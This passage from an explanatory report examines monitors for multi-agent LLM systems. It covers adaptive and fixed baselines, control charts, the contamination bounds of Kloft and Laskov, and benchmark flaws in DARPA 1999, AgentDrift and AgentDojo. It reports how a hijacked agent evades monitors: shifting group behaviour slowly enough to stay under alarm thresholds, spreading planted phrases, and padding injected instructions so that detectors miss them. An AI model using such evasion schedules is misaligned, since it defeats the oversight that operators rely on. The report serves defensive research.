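Now suppose the company has no new suppliers, but an attacker controls the agent that reads invoices and wants to add 40 words of instructions to its messages. If the attacker adds one word a day, the reading is typically 5.5 words above the average of the previous ten days, and it would have to be about 26 words above to raise an alarm. After 40 days the messages average 160 words, and the adaptive baseline treats that as normal. The fixed baseline would have raised an alarm on most days after about day 24.

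### Five agents that learn from each other

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents had to answer 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and ten with answers that changed from time to time, such as today's weather. Each agent started with the answers to its own share of the questions and could learn the rest only from the others. At every step, each agent picked another and asked it five questions.

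Agents that kept the first answer they heard were soon scoring only about 20% on the changing questions, no better than chance. Those that gave more weight to recent memories did much better. The agents therefore had to keep changing their answers to stay accurate.

The monitor questioned the agents, turned their replies into embeddings and compared them across agents and over time. It reduced the results to one number per step for the whole group, and Helm and colleagues plotted these numbers on a control chart. This requires more access than most message monitors have, since an operator who can only watch traffic can't question the agents.

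The fixed baseline used steps 100 to 300. After that, ordinary learning pushed the group's number below the lower limit, and the chart kept raising false alarms. With an adaptive baseline that used the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

Helm and colleagues then had one agent turn against the others at step 400. It began to answer some questions with a planted phrase, with a probability that rose to 75%. When the rise took ten steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart adjusted its limits as the attack progressed, and the monitored number stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply after the sudden attack but partly recovered, whereas under the slow attack it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

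To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues simulated three conditions 100 times each: no attack, an attack that built up over 100 steps, and one that built up over 800. They used a simple program in place of a language model, which would have been expensive to run hundreds of times. The program gave the correct answer if it was in an agent's memory and otherwise replied "I don't know". When it retrieved the planted phrase, it repeated it 80% of the time, roughly as often as real models had. In a comparison, the program and the language model produced similar results.

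The faster attack caused a clear spike in alarms whether the limits were two, three or five standard deviations from the average. The slower one caused fewer alarms at every setting, and at five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no attack. Narrower limits made the slower attack more likely to be noticed but also raised more false alarms.

They used the same kind of program to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. In one of the largest, each agent was connected to about 1,000 others and 100 agents were compromised. By the end, 57% of the honest agents had stored the planted phrase, and the chart had raised no more alarms than in matching runs without an attack. Results varied widely with the set-up. In a network of the same size with ten compromised agents and about nine connections per agent, the phrase reached only 1% of honest agents. With 50 questions instead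 of 500, a single compromised agent spread the phrase to every honest agent, but alarms also rose by 40–80% in networks of 1,000 or more agents.

### Why a lasting shift disappears

The adaptive chart measures only how far the latest reading lies from the average of its window, in standard deviations. Adding 40 to every reading, including the latest, leaves that distance the same. Once a shift has lasted for the whole window, every reading includes it, and the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. An adaptive chart can therefore detect a lasting shift only within one window of its start. The shift also gets harder to detect during that time, because the window average is halfway to the new level by the midpoint.

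Helm and colleagues prove that a patient attacker can exploit this. In their proof, compromised agents give a fixed total number of bad answers but spread them over more and more windows. The total effect on the group stays the same, but the change within any one window and the extra chance of an alarm both shrink towards zero. This works for any shift up to a certain size if the attacker controls enough agents. An attacker would need about four times as long to halve the extra chance of an alarm, according to a rougher calculation in the paper.

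The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Without an attack, the readings are independent and always come from the same distribution, which rarely produces extreme values.
- Up to a certain total, the shift is proportional to the number of bad answers, however slowly they arrive.
- The size of the shift becomes more predictable as the number of compromised agents grows.
- When bad answers are rarer, each step changes the reading less.

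Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption holds neither in practice nor in their own simulations, though they expect they can relax it. They have not shown that real groups of agents satisfy the others. The assumption about slow attacks seems especially doubtful where people correct mistakes. If the invoice company checks every supplier's account against bank records once a month, the checks may remove false details as fast as a slow attacker adds them. Agents that store each other's claims without checking them are closer to what the theorem assumes.

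A second theorem combines this result with the weakness of fixed baselines to describe a trade-off between learning and security. Adaptive baselines can follow legitimate change but miss slow attacks, while fixed baselines can catch slow attacks but raise alarms when legitimate change exceeds their limits. The theorem puts the probability of such an alarm close to 1. That is too high for a single reading when the average has moved only just past the limit, because about half of readings will raise an alarm. The conclusion still holds because an alarm is practically certain over many readings.

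The proof covers only these two designs. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can follow all legitimate change and also catch every attacker. For a monitor with access only to traffic, this is clearly true in the extreme case where an attack looks exactly like a legitimate change. It is less obvious for a monitor that also has records of new suppliers, software updates or verified bank accounts. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain even for monitors with access to more data, such as agents' tool calls or internal activations, but they leave the question open.

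### Contaminated baselines

An attacker can weaken a baseline by contaminating the data it learns from, a problem researchers knew about long before AI agents. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) examines a detector that averages its training data and accepts anything within a certain radius of that average. An attacker can repeatedly send data from just inside the edge of the accepted area, on the side nearest the intended attack. Each item moves the average slightly toward the attack, until the detector accepts the attack itself.

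Keeping only recent data lets a baseline follow legitimate change, but also makes it much easier for an attacker to move. Suppose a detector starts with 1,000 items and an attacker wants to move the average by three radii. If the detector keeps all its data, each new item affects the average less, and the attacker needs at least 19,000 items. If it keeps only the latest 1,000, the attacker needs about 3,000.

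These numbers assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If harmless data keeps arriving as well, it pulls the average back. For an attacker who supplies a share s of the data, Kloft and Laskov prove a limit on the expected shift, however long the attack lasts:

shift ≤ s ÷ (1 − s) radii

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the average by only about a twentieth of a radius. Moving it by a whole radius takes half the traffic. This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the harmless data, but Kloft and Laskov show that nearly the same limit holds without that assumption if the operator stops updating the baseline and returns to a safe one whenever false alarms become too frequent.

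This result is much more encouraging than the one by Helm and colleagues, mainly because Kloft and Laskov assume that harmless traffic stays centred on the same point. Agents that learn from each other break this assumption. Once honest agents repeat a false claim, their messages help move the baseline, and the attacker no longer has to send most of the data.

The limit is also a reason to be careful with separate baselines for each agent. If an attacker takes over one of 20 equally busy agents, the attacker supplies 5% of the data for a group baseline but all of the data for that agent's own baseline, where the limit offers no protection. Separate baselines do make it easier to notice when one agent suddenly changes its behavior, so an operator may want both kinds.

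### Using both kinds of baseline

A company can run an adaptive baseline to catch sudden attacks and keep a fixed one to show how far traffic has moved since the start. Triggering an alarm for every reading outside the fixed baseline's limits would cause constant false alarms, so staff could instead check once a month whether known events explain the total change. If messages had grown by 40 words, new suppliers with long invoices might account for 35 of them, and staff could investigate the other five. An attacker would then have to keep the unexplained part too small for anyone to investigate. This is less reliable than an immediate alarm, but it requires only 12 reviews a year.

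Another option is to add up small deviations. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = old total + distance − allowance (or 0 if the result is negative)

The distance is the number of standard deviations by which the latest reading exceeds the average, and the allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up. With a fixed baseline, such a chart detects slow attacks well but also accumulates legitimate change. With an adaptive baseline, the attacker who adds one word a day produces an average distance of 0.64. If the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by about 0.14 a day and may eventually raise an alarm. An attacker who adds half a word a day produces an average distance of 0.34, so the total tends to fall back to zero.

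In this example, the cumulative chart lengthens the attack from about 40 days to about 80. The extra time can help if the company might find the compromised agent some other way in the meantime. Helm and colleagues suggest running cumulative and ordinary charts together, because a schedule that evades one may not evade the other. They agree that using both doesn't remove the trade-off when both charts learn their baseline from recent data.

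### Resetting only after recorded changes

An operator could also keep a fixed baseline and reset it only after an approved change, such as a new model. A slow attack would then keep moving away from the baseline until the next reset. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends much of what this requires: a fixed "golden baseline", a log of approved changes to prompts, and tracking of model version changes.

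This should suit the invoice system, where the company controls the prompts and knows when it takes on a supplier. It works less well when other organisations can change the agents' models or tools unannounced, as happened with many of the MCP servers in Kraishan's census. The public registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so an operator can't rely on it to learn what has changed. Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Some of these moves were probably routine, but a hostile takeover could look the same.

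An operator can partly fill this gap by saving a copy of each tool's description and requiring new approval whenever the description changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact content and regularly checking all servers. It found that concentrating on servers with a history of changes misses some descriptions that need another review.

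A recorded change can still be unsafe. *SchemaCaps* (2026) concerns tool updates that keep every old request valid but quietly let an agent do more than before. If the company treats such an update as routine and resets its baseline, use of the new powers becomes part of normal traffic. An attacker can also exploit the reset, because any manipulation during the new training period becomes part of the baseline. A log of approved changes also won't include what agents learn from each other, the kind of change that caused the false alarms in the study by Helm and colleagues.

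### Learning about attacks faster than about normal traffic

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the trade-off with a system that updates its knowledge of attacks quickly and its baseline of normal behaviour slowly. In each round, the system estimates whether the traffic looks more like known attacks or like normal traffic, and uses this to set how fast it learns about attacks. It also estimates how far the messages have moved from recent normal ones, and uses this to set how fast the baseline changes. By default, it learns about attacks ten times as fast as it updates the baseline.

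The test of the system ran for 100 rounds. Attacks and normal behaviour stayed stable for the first 30. In the next 40, a new variant of attack appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour also shifted. The last 30 rounds introduced entirely new types of attack. The table compares the system with INFA-Guard, the detector described earlier that smooths its estimates over time, and with a version of INFA-Guard that updates everything at one speed.

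| | INFA-Guard | INFA-Guard with updates | OpenEvoShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that succeeded, rounds 1–30 | 23% | 23% | 20% |
| Injections that succeeded, rounds 31–70 | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Injections that succeeded, rounds 71–100 | 63% | 41% | 29% |
| New types of attack detected | 3% | 19% | 62% |

OpenEvoShield's false-positive rate rose from 3.5% in the first phase to 4.8% in the last, compared with 8.5% in the last phase when its learning speeds were equal. In one example, normal agents received two new tools in the same round that an attacker began flooding the group's memory with false information. OpenEvoShield wrongly flagged at most about 4% of harmless agents, compared with 18% for the detector that updated at one speed. OpenEvoShield's defense success rate fell to 72% at first and recovered to 87% within six rounds.

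These results show that updating helps when attacks change, but not whether a baseline can avoid following a patient attacker. OpenEvoShield learns from the correct answer in each round, including which agents were compromised. A real operator would have to get those answers from investigations, which are slow and miss some attacks. Zhang and colleagues also did not test attackers who knew how the detector worked, so no attacker in their tests tried to shift the baseline gradually.

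Each update moves the centre of the baseline by a small fraction of its distance from the newest data. At the published default learning speed of 0.0001 per round, the centre would cover about 1% of the distance to a new normal in 100 rounds. The system can raise this speed when it detects a change in normal behaviour, but in the example with the new tools the speed peaked at 0.00038, which is still very slow. The centre therefore behaved almost like a fixed baseline during the test, and the low false-positive rate probably came mainly from other parts of the system, such as a language model trained to recognise normal conversations. Over thousands of rounds the centre would move much further, and an attacker who acted slowly enough could move it too.

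## Whether good test scores carry over to real use

OpenEvoShield could learn from correct labels because its designers had planted the attacks. Most detectors for agents also got their scores in tests with planted attacks. Such a test can overstate how well a detector works if the planted attacks differ from harmless traffic in some way that real attacks wouldn't. Network security researchers found this problem in their own best-known test more than twenty years ago.

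### The DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999. Real traffic contains private data, so the laboratory simulated the network of a small air force base. Software on a few machines imitated hundreds of users, and the emails came from public mailing lists or from a program that generated text using realistic word pairs. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three training weeks in 1999 contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what normal traffic looked like.

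*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports the organisers' results from a test with more than 200 attacks of 58 types. False alarms stayed below ten a day, and the four best systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that nobody had shown the simulated traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless garbage, such as packets with contradictory settings and sudden floods from faulty software. The simulated base also seemed to have too little traffic. McHugh estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a site with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second.

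The attacks were unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attack on real networks. Nearly all the attacks that went beyond probing hit a handful of machines, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the others. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this, and he acknowledged that the DARPA tests were the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison.

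In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed how much the simulation could distort the results. They built a detector that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte (a number from 0 to 255) of the packet that opens a connection, and raised an alarm if that number had never appeared in training. They tried different bytes on the labelled practice data, as any participant could have done, and kept the promising ones for the real test. One version, which read only the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address, caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as good as the top systems.

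This version worked because the simulated attackers used addresses that had not appeared in the harmless training traffic. Many of the attacks it caught were on public websites and mail servers, where a real operator would expect new addresses every day. Another version read a counter that limits how long a packet can travel. Many attack packets had a value of 253, probably because of how the laboratory had connected its machines.

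Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server:

| Byte the detector reads | Simulated traffic | Mixed with real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Third number of the sender's address | 79 attacks, 43 false alarms | 0 attacks, 0 false alarms |
| Packet's travel counter | 24 attacks, 4 false alarms | 5 attacks, 43 false alarms |

The first version stopped raising alerts, presumably because real visitors had used every possible number during training. Three serious detectors also caught fewer attacks on the mixed traffic, though for more plausible reasons.

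None of this proves that the 1999 participants relied on such giveaways, but their scores could not rule it out, since a useless detector scored about as well. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) noted in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that the data was still widely used despite its known flaws.

### High scores when attacks are rare

Tests of agent detectors have some of the same weaknesses. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations, including those of SentinelAgent and Agent-Sentry. In test sets with both harmless and bad items, 16% to 86% of the items were attacks or other anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. Only one tested the detector against attackers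 who adapted to it.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial records of agents using tools. In some, an agent obeys instructions planted in a tool's output. Each record covers one agent's tool calls rather than messages between agents, and most of the detectors learned from labelled attacks. The results therefore apply only indirectly to baselines for multi-agent systems.

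They set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then calculated what share of alarms would be right if 2% of runs were attacks:

| What the detector uses | AUROC | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as number of steps and length of tool results | 0.830 | 28% | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 19% | 0.076 |
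| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| All the words in the record | 0.999 | 0% | close to 1 |

The detector would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one, despite a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.879. If only one run in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct.

Precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the test. The detector that combines behaviour with tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, but 39% of harmless runs meant to be hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. So a company that knew its exact attack rate could still be wrong about precision by a factor of three.

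### Tools the detector has never seen

The census of MCP servers found that agents' tools change often. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more and more tools from trained detectors. The table compares the two extremes.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False positives, all familiar | False positives, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
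| Behaviour | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.88 | 0.79 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and order of calls | 0.94 | 0.67 | 4.5% | 74% |

The best of the three became the worst. The rankings began to change when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, so a company could have this problem without replacing all its tools.

This is partly due to how the second detector calculates its score. It adds up the evidence from each feature, and a run with no familiar tools has a count of zero for every feature, which no training run had. When Abbasi and colleagues kept a whole field of work, such as banking, out of the training data, these zeros alone multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven compared with an average training run, regardless of what the agent had done.

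Much of this is easy to fix. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the third detector with a fifth of the tool names hidden at random, so that it would learn to work without them. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were unfamiliar, although its AUROC still fell to 0.79.

Thresholds also failed because all of a detector's scores shifted in new fields, a problem this remedy doesn't address. One such detector used embeddings of each step, which treat a new tool's name as more text. In fields it had not trained on, it still usually ranked attacks above harmless runs, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. But with the old threshold, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the five fields, and it caught only 35% of attacks in banking. Baselines can fail in the same way, as happened with AcMAS when its agents moved on to a new kind of work.

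Some of the detectors also relied on the length of tool results, which attackers control. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to have shorter tool results, probably because of how the software wrote them. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction cut the share of attacks caught from 77% to 3% for the detector with tool counts, and from 68% to zero for the one that uses the order of calls. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether agents would still obey the longer instructions.

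### From one benchmark to another

A harder test is to train a detector on one benchmark and try it on another. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They used 2,294 runs in which a planted instruction had succeeded and 392 with no attack. For comparison, they also trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on tasks not used in training.

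| What the detector uses | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | After training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour and order of calls | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| All the words | 0.52 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at chance level on AgentDojo. The detector in the last row, which reads all the words, was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but it had learned patterns that came from how each set of records was made. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training runs and 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. A rule that looks only for those phrases, a modern equivalent of Mahoney and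 Chan's one-byte detector, has an AUROC of 0.998.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their tasks, where their records came from and what they count as an attack. Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference caused the failure, and they tested only one pair of benchmarks in one direction. Detectors might carry over better between two companies that use similar agents for similar work.

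One monitor's performance did carry over. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's free security software LlamaFirewall, uses a language model as a judge rather than a baseline. The model is given the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. It isn't given the tool results, so instructions planted in them can't reach it directly. Without training on either benchmark, AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, both with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

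Its alarms were less impressive. AlignmentCheck flags a run if it objects to any single step, which had these results:

| Model | Benchmark | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 0.05 |

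With the open model, at least nine alarms in ten would be false on either benchmark. The newer model did much better on AgentDojo and worse on AgentDrift, so a company could not have used its results on one benchmark to predict its false alarms on the other. The AgentDojo figures may slightly overstate performance, because Meta had evaluated the same instructions on that benchmark.

This is still the most encouraging result in the study. Checking whether an action fits the user's request seems to carry over to new settings better than learned patterns do. However, this check would not catch the forged invoice, because the user asked the agent to pay a supplier's invoice.

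### When normal and abnormal data come from different places

Because a baseline needs only normal data, it is easy to collect normal runs from one place and attacks from another. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a graph-based detector that learns only from harmless runs. The detector caught 89% of 808 anomalous runs and wrongly flagged 0.89% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct, a far higher share than for most of the detectors Abbasi and colleagues tested.

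In Skynet's tests, all the harmless runs came from one dataset and all the anomalous ones from three others, so a detector could score well simply by recognising the dataset. Skynet's designers argue that using data from independent groups avoids bias, and they removed text and differences in length from the data they gave to competing graph-based detectors. Even so, GUARDIAN, one of these detectors, caught every anomaly in two of the three anomalous datasets, but only 18% in the third, with a single false alarm among 562 harmless runs. The first two datasets were evidently easy to tell from the harmless one. A company's own attacked and normal runs would be much more alike.

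### A benchmark of agents' own mistakes

*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann et al., 2026) avoids this problem by taking normal and abnormal items from the same runs. It is also one of the few benchmarks that cover several agents working together. The agents try to leave a simulated escape room. One finds a genuine clue among fakes, a second solves the problem in it, and a third uses the answer to adjust an instrument such as a thermometer. In harder rooms, a fourth decides which puzzle to attempt next. The software that builds each room also records the correct answers, so it can label every action without a human or a language model. Anyone can generate new rooms and run them with newer models, which should keep the benchmark from going out of date as the DARPA data did.

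Ma and colleagues tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, 19.7% of which were wrong. The agents ran on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Method | What it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | Labelled normal and wrong actions | 0.88 |
| G-Safeguard | Labelled normal and wrong actions | 0.83 |
| DeepSAD (a neural network) | Normal actions and a few labelled errors | 0.80 |
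| DOMINANT | Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| One-class SVM (draws a boundary around normal data) | Normal actions only | 0.60 |
| BlindGuard | Normal actions only | 0.42 |
| Random scores | Nothing | 0.49 |

In the escape room, BlindGuard did no better than guessing, although it had averaged 0.79 in its designers' tests. DOMINANT did best among the methods that learn from normal data alone, even though it had often done no better than guessing against injections in those earlier tests. BlindGuard probably did poorly because it compares agents with each other, and each agent in the escape room has a different job.

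DOMINANT's lead is also weaker than it looks. Instrument adjustments were wrong 43% of the time, compared with 0.5% for checks on whether a puzzle was solved. A detector can therefore score well by giving every adjustment a high anomaly score, without recognising any mistakes. When Ma and colleagues compared only actions of the same kind, DOMINANT averaged 0.45 and the one-class SVM 0.61, while XGBoost still averaged 0.78.

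These anomalies are the agents' own errors, not attacks. A wrong sum usually looks like a right one with different digits, so it resembles the false bank account but is quite unlike an agent that suddenly asks for passwords. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence about blatant attacks. It does support the more general point that a few labelled examples can help more than a large record of normal traffic, since DeepSAD reached 0.80 with labels for only about 5% of the errors.

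The results also depended on which model the agents used. Errors by DeepSeek-R1 were generally easier to detect than errors by the GPT models. One detector, a language model given a few labelled examples, had an AUROC almost 0.38 higher on the easiest model than on the hardest. A company that changes its agents' model can't assume that the detector will perform as well as before.

### What other benchmarks measure

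*GAMMAF*, a 2026 benchmark by Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, provides a common framework for comparing graph-based detectors in multi-agent systems. In *CATCHBENCH*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead examine how early someone could notice that an agent will fail or has too many permissions.

CatchBench covers 1,187 descriptions of agents' tools and permissions and 1,162 recorded runs. Like MAADBench, it mostly measures ordinary failures, but Zhao and colleagues checked their own data unusually thoroughly for clues that give away the answer.

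The task of spotting permissions that an agent doesn't need draws on six sources. In one of them, the tool the agent needs always comes first in the list. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags all the others, without reading their names, found all 510 unnecessary tools and made no mistakes.

Length was another giveaway in a set of coding tasks, where failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. Adding information about how the steps of a run depend on each other seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.15 over a detector that assumed a straight-line relationship between length and failure. When Zhao and colleagues let that relationship follow a curve, the gain disappeared. On customer-service tasks, a gain of about 0.05 remained.

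On the coding tasks, a version of GUARDIAN scored 0.767, and ECOD, a general-purpose anomaly detector that uses only simple counts of what happened in each run, scored 0.765. The difference is too small to show that either is better. A company should therefore try a simple detector before paying for one designed for agents.

### Testing on a company's own traffic

An operator can measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic without labelled attacks. If only one message in 10,000 is manipulated, almost all traffic is harmless, so the share of messages that raise an alarm closely estimates the false-positive rate, unless that rate is itself tiny. The company with 100,000 messages a day would have enough data within a day to check for a rate as low as one in 10,000. It should still run the detector for at least a month before acting on alarms, because the end of the month or a new tool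 may bring unusual traffic.

Resetting the threshold this way limits the number of alarms but doesn't make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless runs. Abbasi and colleagues tried it with 200 unlabelled runs from a field their detectors had not trained on. The false-positive rate of the detector with tool counts fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. The detector that uses the order of calls, with its threshold reset for a 2% attack rate, caught only 12–27% of attacks.

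The detection rate is harder to measure, because a company has to supply the attacks. The invoice company could ask its staff to send some forged invoices through the system. If all the forgeries came from the same test account or arrived on a Friday afternoon, a detector might catch them for that reason alone. The company can check for this easily with Mahoney and Chan's trick, which is to build a few detectors that shouldn't work, such as one that looks only at the time an invoice arrived. If one of them catches the forgeries, the staff need to plant the forgeries differently before trusting any other detector's score.
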